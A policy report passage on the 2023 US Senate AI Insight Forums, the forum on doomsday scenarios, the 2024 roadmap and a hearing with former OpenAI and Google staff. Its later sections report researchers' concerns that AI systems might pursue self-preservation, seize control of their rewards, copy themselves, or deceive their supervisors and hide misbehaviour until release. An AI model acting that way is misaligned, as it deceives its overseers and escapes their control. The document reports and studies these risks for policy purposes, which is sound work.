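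He was less specific about who should speak on it. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he asked for help from sceptics both outside the industry, such as labour and civil rights groups, and inside it, with technical experience. A university professor who fears that people will lose control of AI doesn't obviously belong to either group.

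### How a forum ran

The hosts split the opening forum, which lasted about six hours, into two sessions. Seddiq, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, reported that Schumer would lead the morning and Rounds the afternoon, and that some of the technology executives planned to leave at lunch and send deputies. The hosts asked the questions. Other senators could not speak, according to Axios, but could submit written questions.

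Later forums were shorter, with the one on innovation taking three hours. From November the hosts held most of them two to a day, at about two hours each. Axios' *Elections and privacy featured in next AI forums* (2023) lists one from 10:30 to 12:30 and another from 2:30 to 4:30. The hosts divided these sessions into two one-hour parts, often one on risks and one on benefits or solutions, and took turns leading them.

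This left little time for each guest. The forum on doomsday scenarios had 17 guests and lasted two hours, which would have given each guest about seven minutes if the senators had said nothing. Guests at the opening forum would have had about 16 minutes each. A witness at a committee hearing can speak for much longer than seven minutes once the questions start, so after September the forums no longer had much advantage for anyone with a long argument. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who attended the forum on high-impact uses of AI, told Tech Policy Press that she never got the time to raise her hand again and talk about discrimination in banking.

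Guests could say more in written statements, which Schumer's office published afterwards. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Insight Forum Testimonies*, recommends the Tech Policy Press collection as a way to see how differently big technology companies and unions frame an issue such as privacy. The published statements don't cover every guest. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists 15 names, while Tech Policy Press counted 17 guests that day. The statements contain only what guests prepared in advance and don't show whether a senator read them or anyone in the room replied.

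Senators' attendance fell quickly. More than 65 came to the opening forum. About 20 attended at least part of the innovation forum, along with some 60 staff members, guests told VentureBeat. On 1 November, votes on a spending package kept many senators away. About ten joined the hosts for the afternoon session, one guest estimated in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. On 6 December, only two senators besides the hosts, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, attended any of the forum on doomsday scenarios, according to Tech Policy Press, whereas thirteen senators had come to Altman's hearing in May.

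Senate staff, who draft most legislation, kept attending the forums. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, said he saw around 80 of them taking notes at the forum on transparency and copyright. Tech Policy Press described the room for the forum on doomsday scenarios as more crowded than usual. Risk researchers who spoke there reached few senators directly but may have reached many of their advisers.

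### The 165 seats

The table uses the Tech Policy Press lists for every forum except the first. The names for the first forum come from news reports that the trade association CDIA compiled and from VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening forum on AI in general | 22 | 0 | 3 |
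| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 November | Jobs and the workforce | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk and doomsday scenarios | 17 | 3 | 5 |
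| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 165 | 4 (2.4%) | 9 (5.5%) |

The 165 seats went to 161 people, and no AI risk researcher was invited twice. Tech Policy Press wrote that only two guests attended more than one forum, but four people were on two guest lists. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended both the opening forum and the one on national security. Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, was on the lists for the forums on innovation and doomsday scenarios. She may have missed the doomsday forum, since the official collection has no statement from her for it, but that would still leave three repeat guests.

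Organisations could also attend several forums by sending different people. Microsoft sent a current employee to four forums, which gave it as many seats as the whole strict count. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, had three seats. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto against regulating AI, had two. Its seats were at the innovation forum and the doomsday forum, the only ones with guests from the strict count, so every risk researcher in that count attended alongside one of the firm's partners.

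Tech Policy Press also sorted the 108 guests at the first six forums by sector. It counted 44 (41%) from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia, and the rest included two state officials. Civil society covered unions, civil rights groups and think tanks ranging from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Like Ban and colleagues' categories, these sectors give little information about a guest's views on catastrophic risk.

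### Who counts as a risk researcher on the lists

The strict count includes four guests: Tegmark at the innovation forum, and Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon at the doomsday forum. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on the control of advanced AI for longer than almost any other group. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute and had helped write its open letter asking for a pause.

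The broad count adds five people from AI companies. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI attended the doomsday forum. Altman, Elon Musk and Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, attended the opening forum. Musk was listed as the head of X and Tesla, but he had founded an AI developer, xAI, a few months earlier. He had also signed the pause letter, and Seddiq called him "an AI doomsdayer" in contrast to the optimistic Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Zuckerberg also ran an AI developer, but neither count includes him because he didn't argue that AI could cause a catastrophe.

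Three other guests could reasonably go into the strict count. Mackenzie Arnold worked at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, but attended the privacy and liability forum as a liability specialist. Arnold argued in a written statement that Section 230 shouldn't protect the makers of generative AI, because such systems create content rather than merely host it. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had begun to warn about AI in 2023 but was still best known for criticizing social media. Rocco Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that worked on biological threats, so AI was only part of his subject. Counting all three would give seven strict seats, or 4.2%, and 12 broad ones, or 7.3%.

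On any of these counts, the Senate treated catastrophic risk as one subject among nine and invited nearly all the independent specialists on it to that session. They had three of its 17 seats, or 18%, and including company insiders raises the broad figure to 29%. At the other eight forums, the strict count is one seat out of 148. Union representatives were spread more widely. They had five of the 15 seats at the workforce forum but also spoke at several others, and by the end of November they had taken 13 of 127 seats. Tegmark was the only risk researcher to have had a seat by then.

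Grouping the risk researchers together gave them two hours on their own subject, more than any of them could expect at a hearing on AI in general. It also meant they were absent when senators discussed other matters to which their proposals applied. Nobody from the strict count attended the session on liability, although Russell and Bengio had asked for binding rules for companies. Nobody from it attended the session on national security either, where guests discussed how fast to expand military AI and industry guests asked the government to "make big bets on AI". According to Tech Policy Press, the people who pushed back were a union president and two civil liberties lawyers.

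The opening forum had the largest Senate audience but no independent risk researcher. Schumer said afterwards, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, that some guests had raised "doomsday scenarios" and that only government could set the necessary limits. He didn't say who had raised them. All the guests had raised their hands when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. If Altman, Musk or Clark brought up the doomsday scenarios, most of the Senate heard the case for worrying about AI from people who were building it, as Blumenthal's subcommittee had in May.

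### Closed doors and the balance of guests

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the opening forum both before and after it was held. Seddiq quotes her as saying that the companies would get to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". She also complained that billionaires were lobbying in private with no questions from senators. Hawley agreed with her on little else, but The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* quotes him calling it "ridiculous" that monopolists should tell senators how to regulate them. He had a stake in the matter, since he and Blumenthal had published their own framework five days before the forum.

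Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the 22 guests, criticized the guest list on X. She wrote that many chief executives would only repeat what their policy and publicity teams told them, and that civil society, academia and advocacy groups had far too few places. She suspected that officials wrongly assumed these groups knew less about the technology. Clément Delangue, an executive at Hugging Face, also doubted that the list was very representative.

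The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22, but the list has only 11 current or former ones. Adding Clark, whom the article placed with the researchers and advocates, makes 12 technology leaders, still more than half. The other ten included three union leaders, the heads of two civil rights groups and of the film industry's trade association, Raji, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified to the House Science Committee in June.

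In response to the complaint about the guests, Schumer told the Senate that the group was "balanced and diverse", with people from labour, civil rights, academia and defence as well as technology, and Heinrich said the hosts remained committed to hearing a range of views. Neither addressed the decision to hold the forums behind closed doors. Schumer's defence is fair if balance means including many kinds of organisation, but much weaker if it means that no one kind has a majority.

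Capps, the Howso chief executive, gave the best defence of the closed doors. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that privacy had kept the discussion focused, because nobody was trying to get a clip on television, and that the senators' questions were better informed than he had expected. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected very little from the opening forum, said she learned a lot. In *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, accepted that lawmakers sometimes need to sit and listen but wanted future forums to let them ask questions without fear of looking uninformed. It argued that barring most senators from asking anything had wasted the main benefit of privacy.

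Warren's worry that nobody would push back was partly wrong about the later forums. At the session on high-impact uses, Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, described how his software had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers, and a labour leader replied that others used such tools to watch workers and unmask protesters. People in the room told Tech Policy Press that Ton-That got a notable share of the time, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. That freedom could also work against a guest. Tegmark said that another guest shut him down when he tried to raise the race towards superintelligence at the innovation forum. At a hearing, the committee chair would normally have protected his five minutes. Other guests were pleased that arguments about existential risk hadn't taken over that session, so they may have thought the exchange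 was well chaired.

Several guests thought the balance improved after September. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, was unhappy with the opening list but glad that later forums "included more diverse voices". Capps said that by the end there were many people "who do real work". The sector counts support this view. If 12 or 13 of the 44 industry guests at the first six forums attended the opening one, industry's share of the seats fell from more than half at that forum to a little over a third at the next five.

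Tech Policy Press called the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine, with two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests and most of the rest from technology or defence. Schumer put his opening questions to Schmidt, who asked for more government money for military AI. When the hosts published their policy roadmap in May 2024, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had attended the innovation forum, called the process "skewed and overbalanced", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

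None of these critics asked for more AI risk researchers. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wanted more organisations that represent Black, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wanted to be included. Venkatasubramanian wanted a forum on civil rights. The hosts never held one, although civil rights groups took at least ten seats across the series. The opening forum had no independent risk researcher on its list, but it encouraged Daniel Colson, a co-founder of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI. He told The Daily Beast that the forum had convinced him that Congress was starting to take the technology seriously.

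## The Senate forum on doomsday scenarios and the roadmap that followed

The eighth Insight Forum, on the morning of 6 December 2023, was the only one of the nine devoted to the risk researchers' subject. Its title was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", alignment being the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. It met two weeks after OpenAI reinstated Altman, whom its board had dismissed. Five months later the four senators who had hosted the forum published their plan for AI legislation, which can be compared with what the researchers had asked for.

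### Seventeen guests in two hours

| Type of guest | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI risk researchers | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon, Stuart Russell |
| Staff of AI developers | 2 | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI) |
| Heads of other technology companies | 2 | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) |
| Investors | 2 | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund) |
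| Think tanks and research institutes | 3 | Huey-Meei Chang (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) |
| Other academics | 2 | Renée Cummings (University of Virginia), Alexander Titus (University of Southern California) |
| Unions and advocacy groups | 2 | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO), Okezue Bell (Fidutam) |
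| Biosecurity consultants | 1 | Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific) |

Three of the 17 guests, Ng, Casado and Omaar, submitted statements arguing that fears of catastrophe were exaggerated or misleading. The forum included the same number of independent risk researchers. Six guests worked for technology companies or invested in them.

In his opening statement, Schumer (2023) announced that he and Young would lead the hour on risks and that Rounds and Heinrich would lead the hour on remedies. He said the goal was to consider "what guardrails, if any" the country needed, not to cause panic. He also asked for new metaphors, because he thought AI was more dangerous than electricity but, in most uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. The guests' written statements often used the old comparisons. Russell mentioned nuclear power, Bengio mentioned uranium, and Ng spent several paragraphs on electric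 motors.

The two hours allowed each guest an average of at most seven minutes. Schumer's opening question, which each guest had up to thirty seconds to answer, could have taken eight and a half minutes of the first hour. If the guests had shared the remaining time equally, the three independent risk researchers would have had about 20 minutes between them, with only about ten in the hour on remedies.

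They also put their case to only six senators, the four hosts and two visitors, the fewest visitors on any of Tech Policy Press's lists. The subject was probably not the main reason for the low turnout, since only five visiting senators came to the copyright forum a week earlier and five to the national security forum that same afternoon.

### The probability of doom

Schumer began by asking each guest for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). "P(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and "p(hope)" is its optimistic counterpart.

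Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits. He told Tech Policy Press that he didn't find an exact number very useful, because the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all unacceptably high. Some guests found it surreal to hear the term in the Senate. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to raise it.

Russell rejected the question of how likely doom was, saying that doom was a decision problem and that people were not "just trying to predict the weather". This is a good objection, because the likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on what governments do to prevent one. A senator who asks for the probability is therefore partly asking for a forecast of the Senate's own behaviour. Omaar also declined to give a number, but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as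 physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Several guests said their p(doom) was zero. According to Russell, these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in AI, who worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was disappointed that people's interests dictated their beliefs so much, and a little surprised that senators had invited people with a reason to deny extreme risk to discuss it.

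Nobody has published the guests' answers, so this can't be checked. For it to be true of everyone with a stake, Kaplan and Mądry must also have said zero. That would have been strange, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives had both signed the statement on extinction risk that spring, and Mądry's job was to prepare for catastrophes. Ng also made the opposite accusation in writing, arguing that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors, nonprofits to raise money, and individuals to earn speaking fees. Both accusations may be partly right, but neither establishes how dangerous AI is.

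Russell argued that people are entitled to be sceptical of a risk if they already know how to solve the problem. Many in the room said there was no risk, he said, but nobody claimed to know how to control machines more capable than people.

Schumer's questions focused on whether anyone could build AGI and whether it should be the biggest worry, according to *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Many guests thought that developers could build it soon. Bell told Tech Policy Press that the more contentious issue was whether AGI should be the main concern. He thought discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers. Haven similarly argued that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing to Americans, according to Data & Society's *Written Statement US Senate AI Insight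 Forum* (2023). The risk researchers therefore faced opposition from people who thought the danger was imaginary as well as those who thought it was a distraction.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. He said AI had great benefits and great risks. He also said government must enforce guardrails so that unscrupulous companies couldn't start a race to the bottom. In his view, alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help it happen quickly. He added that open-source developers could help make AI safer if the leading companies were more open.

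It is hard to believe everyone agreed on that last point, since Bengio and Russell had both written that open-source models increased the danger, while Ng and Casado had defended them. On alignment research, though, Schumer had taken up one of Bengio's main requests and given it the same purpose as Bengio had. He told reporters afterwards that the panellists had brought a calmer approach than other experts who had warned about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. However, one of the panellists, Bourgon, had written that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI too early was human extinction.

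### What Bourgon, Bengio and Russell asked for

Guests could submit up to five pages in advance. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that developers would probably soon build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and that progress wouldn't stop there, just as chess programs hadn't stopped at the level of the best human players. Developers train these systems rather than design them in detail, so nobody really understands why they behave as they do. He expected people to lose control of any smarter-than-human AI built with so little understanding. He said existing systems posed no existential threat, but that solving alignment might take generations.

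Ideally, he wanted a new federal office that could license the most advanced AI development. Until then, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently announced. The institute could stop development if the results revealed a national security emergency. Congress would also clarify when companies are liable for damage.

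His longer-term plan depended on controlling computer chips, because training a leading model without large numbers of expensive chips is very difficult. He asked for a registry of advanced chips with their locations, owners and uses, and for more money to enforce export controls. He wanted the United States eventually to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor let anyone else build it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. This ban had no fixed end date, so it went well beyond the six-month pause that Bengio and Russell had supported in March.

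Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described several ways an AI system could acquire harmful goals. Someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself. Developers might fail to give it the goals they intended, since nobody knows how to do this reliably. Or it might learn to value its training rewards for their own sake and take control to supply them itself. He admitted that nobody could be fully confident about dangers that had not been reproduced in a laboratory.

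Bengio's main proposal was to reverse the burden of proof. A developer of potentially catastrophic AI would have to show that it was safe before fully training it and again before deploying it, much as a drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe. Governments would register models that took a very large amount of computing to train, and a regulator would hold an off-switch. The regulator, rather than a chief executive, would decide whether a company could release a powerful model as open source. Bengio pointed out that researchers had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safeguards from Llama 2, a model Meta had made available to download.

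Bengio also wanted several nonprofit laboratories, funded by governments and spread across liberal democracies, to work on alignment and on defences against rogue AI. He thought having several would prevent any one system, company or government from becoming too powerful. The plan is in some tension with his warning against a race, since it would add new competitors at the frontier. He partly acknowledged this when he wrote that, without progress on control, nobody should set off a race and so create the danger they were trying to avoid.

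Russell made many proposals in July but concentrated on one in December. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said that developers should have to prove to regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them. Because "safe" was too vague, he suggested starting with a few "red lines". These included self-copying and breaking into other computers, both of which he had raised in July, as well as revealing classified information and defaming real people. Regulators would remove from the market any system that crossed a red line. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

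These rules would have been far stricter than they look. In the same statement, Russell said that chatbots already defamed real people, so in 2023 probably no company could have proved that its chatbot would never do it. He might have welcomed that, since he wanted the rules to push companies into making AI more predictable. The shutdown code has a more practical problem, which is that someone who downloaded an open-source model could probably remove the code, given how cheaply people could remove Llama 2's safeguards.

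Russell favored intervening before a company released a model, and Bengio favored intervening before it finished training one. The difference matters for loss of control, because a stolen model, or an AI that can copy itself, could do harm before its developer releases it.

### What the sceptics wrote

Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared regulating models by size to regulating motors by horsepower. A small motor can go into a dangerous medical device and a large one into a harmless car, so regulators control the devices. He wanted the strictest rules for products that reach the most people.

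He also set out a calculation that didn't fit in the thirty seconds Schumer allowed. He supposed that for AI to take over and cause extinction within 100 years, one of the leading systems would have to adopt a goal that involved killing everyone (less than one chance in 1,000), other AI systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (one in 100), and the first system would have to acquire the means (one in 100). Multiplied together, these probabilities come to one in ten million.

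Ng said the calculation was only an illustration and that some of its assumptions were debatable. The result is very sensitive to them. If each step had one chance in ten, the result would be one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The steps also depend on one another. A system clever enough to hide its intentions from other AI systems would probably be better than most at getting weapons, so the last probability should be higher if the earlier steps have happened. Still, listing the steps lets a critic say which one is wrong, which is hard to do with a single figure for p(doom).

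Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, said that "AI doomerism" rested on little or no data and could lead to rules that would help large companies shut out start-ups and let China catch up. He argued that open-source software is safer because more people inspect it for flaws. He also claimed, wrongly, that the industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. In 2023 researchers could explain only small parts of what a large model did, and Bourgon and Russell both based their case on this lack of understanding.

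Omaar (2023) compared fears about AI with some people's fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She argued that halting physics because of such fears would have been a mistake, though she took the risk from AI more seriously than this comparison might suggest. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet, and nobody has a similar record for machines that are smarter than people.

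But she also wrote that policymakers couldn't know which experts were right and so had to contend with the possibility. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it. Ng wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, and for the Energy Department, so their scientists could estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe was. Bourgon had also suggested increasing NIST's budget, to pay for research on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Research and measurement were the main things both sides were prepared to support.

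### The roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees. Its introduction listed the possible harms that had brought the senators together, ending with "potential doomsday scenarios". According to *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the document called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law.

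One of the roadmap's eight sections was about guarding against AI risks. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering long-term as well as immediate risks, and to work out when the government should require testing before release. The table compares the roadmap with the three researchers' requests.

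| Request | Who made it | In the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on testing for dangerous capabilities | Bengio, Bourgon | Adopted in general terms, as funding for risk research and testing |
| More money to enforce export controls | Bourgon | Adopted |
| Proof of safety before release | Bengio, Russell | Softened: committees should decide when to require testing |
| Clearer liability for damage | Bourgon | Softened: committees should consider whether new standards are needed |
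| A regulator's decision on open-source releases | Bengio | Softened: committees should study the effects of different kinds of release |
| Licences for advanced AI development | Bourgon | Absent |
| Power to halt development or withdraw a model | All three | Absent |
| An off-switch for regulators | Bengio, Russell | Absent |
| Registration of powerful models or chips | Bengio, Bourgon | Absent |
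| Public nonprofit laboratories | Bengio | Absent |
| An international body or coalition to control advanced AI | Bourgon, Russell | Absent |

The senators adopted two of the requests, both for spending. They turned three others into questions for committees and left out everything that would have let the government block a company's plans. Such powers had some bipartisan support in the Senate. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing the previous September, in a plan less cautious than that of the four hosts.

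The best evidence that the eighth forum had an effect is a recommendation in the roadmap's national security section, where the senators asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy to match. The request closely follows Schumer's questions of 6 December, and it would have been unusual in a Senate leadership document a year earlier. But it is closer to what Omaar and Ng had proposed than to anything in the three risk researchers' statements. Bengio, Bourgon and Russell believed they already knew enough about the danger to justify binding rules, while the senators asked for an estimate first.

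Young had explained this preference two months before the roadmap came out, when Casado interviewed him at an Andreessen Horowitz event in March 2024 (transcript in Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). Asked for his own p(doom), Young said that it was "low, but not non-existent", and that the first step was to study such dangers before taking more costly action. He also said that the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" when they might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. He thought the hosts had spent at least half of the time on AI's benefits and perhaps should have spent more.

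He was talking to investors, so he may have played up what they would like about the forums. Even so, he was one of the four hosts who had invited the risk researchers, and he believed the process had made regulation less likely. A plan that all four hosts could sign had to suit Young as well as Schumer, who had said in December that the government must create and enforce guardrails. That is probably why the roadmap put so little weight on enforcement five months later.

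### The response, and what became law

The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Tegmark, had attended the innovation forum, was disappointed by the roadmap. Its *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* noted that OpenAI and Google had released new models that same week and said the companies were still racing without meaningful oversight, even though their own leaders had said future AI could cause human extinction. *Vision into Action*, a longer response from the institute, warned that leaving the work to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. It asked for assessment before deployment, audits and licences for the most advanced systems, much the same measures that the senators had passed over.

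Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries a great deal about extinction, went through the roadmap in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He complained that the forums had spent relatively little of their time on existential risk, and the guest lists support his complaint.

Groups more concerned with present harm were at least as critical. Several of them, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, replied with a "shadow report" containing their own proposals for protecting the public. Both the groups that feared doomsday and the groups that thought it was a distraction complained about the lack of binding rules. The senators had committed to very little of what the risk researchers requested, but they had committed to very little of Haven's kind of regulation either.

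Opponents of regulation praised the roadmap most strongly. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, called it a genuine bipartisan compromise and commended the senators for not endorsing research pauses, expansive new regulatory schemes or complex licensing.

Schumer said in November 2023 that legislation would take months, not years. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. None of the other requests in the table had become binding by then either. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

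One recommendation about harm did lead to a law. The senators had supported considering legislation against sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made this a crime. None of the risk researchers had asked for such a law in their statements. The problem already had victims whom members of Congress could meet.

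Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, neither of whom had hosted the forums, raised licensing again in a September 2025 bill. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for signs of self-replication and scheming. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment.

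## The September 2024 hearing with former AI company staff

A year after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, they still had no text for a bill. On 17 September 2024 they brought the framework to the last of their subcommittee's six hearings on AI. The witnesses this time had worked at AI companies or helped to govern one. In his opening remarks, which Hendrix transcribed, Hawley explained that executives had sat in the same seats making rosy predictions, and that they always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying. The new witnesses, he said, could tell senators whether the promises were true.

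### Four insiders

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists four witnesses, two of whom are in the strict count. Helen Toner served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, the month the board dismissed Altman. William Saunders worked for three years on the OpenAI team that studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He resigned in February 2024 because he thought the company was not preparing adequately for the systems it planned to build.

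The other two witnesses worked mainly on harm that AI was already causing. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and helped invent model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. At the time of the hearing, he taught at Berkeley and had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes.

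Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety, which was a slight oversimplification. Toner had been a board director rather than an employee. The committee listed Mitchell as a former Google researcher, though by then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and testified in a personal capacity.

Former insiders can tell senators things that professors like Bengio and Russell can't, such as what happened in the weeks before a launch. They also have weaknesses as witnesses. Toner's confidentiality obligations limited her answers, and the press had already reported the incidents she described. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months earlier. People who resign over safety are not a random sample of a company's staff, and nobody from OpenAI was there to reply. Still, this kind of witness has become more familiar since, most recently with Jacob Coxon, who left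 Anthropic in September 2026.

### What they said about OpenAI

Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that the widest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI. Policymakers tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, while many engineers at the leading companies expected to build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of them also thought it could end in disaster. Toner didn't claim to know how much time was left or how hard AGI would be to control. She complained that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work got done.

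When Blumenthal asked for examples, Toner said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of the joint board it had set up with OpenAI to approve releases. She also said that OpenAI had released a voice assistant the day before a Google event, and that people inside the company had doubted whether it could fully keep its safety commitments in time.

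Hawley read out a statement by Altman that OpenAI conducted extensive testing and brought in outside experts before every release, and asked whether it was accurate. Without accusing Altman of misleading the Senate, Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) wrote that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also wrote that the company's newest system could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, and that the team responsible for controlling future systems no longer existed because its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Near the end of the hearing,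 he estimated at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years.

### Where the witnesses agreed and where they parted

Toner asked for disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems, funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government, and clearer liability. Saunders wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear person or office for them to contact, and outside testing both before and after release. He also supported the independent oversight body in the senators' framework.

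Neither of them asked for an off-switch or a power to halt development, as risk researchers had in 2023. Harris, whose own subject was elections and bias, made the plainest call for licences. He wanted the government to license and register AI systems and the companies that make them, comparing this to the licences that doctors and lawyers need. Toner proposed licensing only the auditors. She called her measures "light-touch" and argued that they would help with present harms as well as future ones. She probably chose this framing deliberately, as she referred the senators to an article on finding common ground among supporters of AI regulation, which she had written with Mackenzie Arnold, a guest at one of the Insight Forums.

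Harris thought this common ground existed. He said that at conferences held by Russell's laboratory he had met hundreds of people who had dedicated their careers to stopping AI from causing human extinction. As a sociologist, he found it hard to judge whether they were right, but he found almost no disagreement with them on policy, because they also wanted liability, licensing and labels on AI-generated content.

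Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, also wrote that the solutions to current harms and existential risk were "largely the same", but her reasoning is open to challenge. She argued that a model learns to do what its training data contains, so one that activates weapons and lies about it was most likely trained on something similar. In her view, developers could therefore predict both discrimination and catastrophe by measuring their data and testing how it affected behaviour. She asked for research money to develop that science, and for companies to document their data and examine foreseeable harms before building a system.

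Saunders feared that a capable enough AI system might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after its release, because developers train systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A record of the training data wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Someone would have to test the model itself, using tests that work even on a system that is trying to pass them. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things that their data doesn't contain. If they can, documentation alone would not be enough to address the risk that worried Saunders most.

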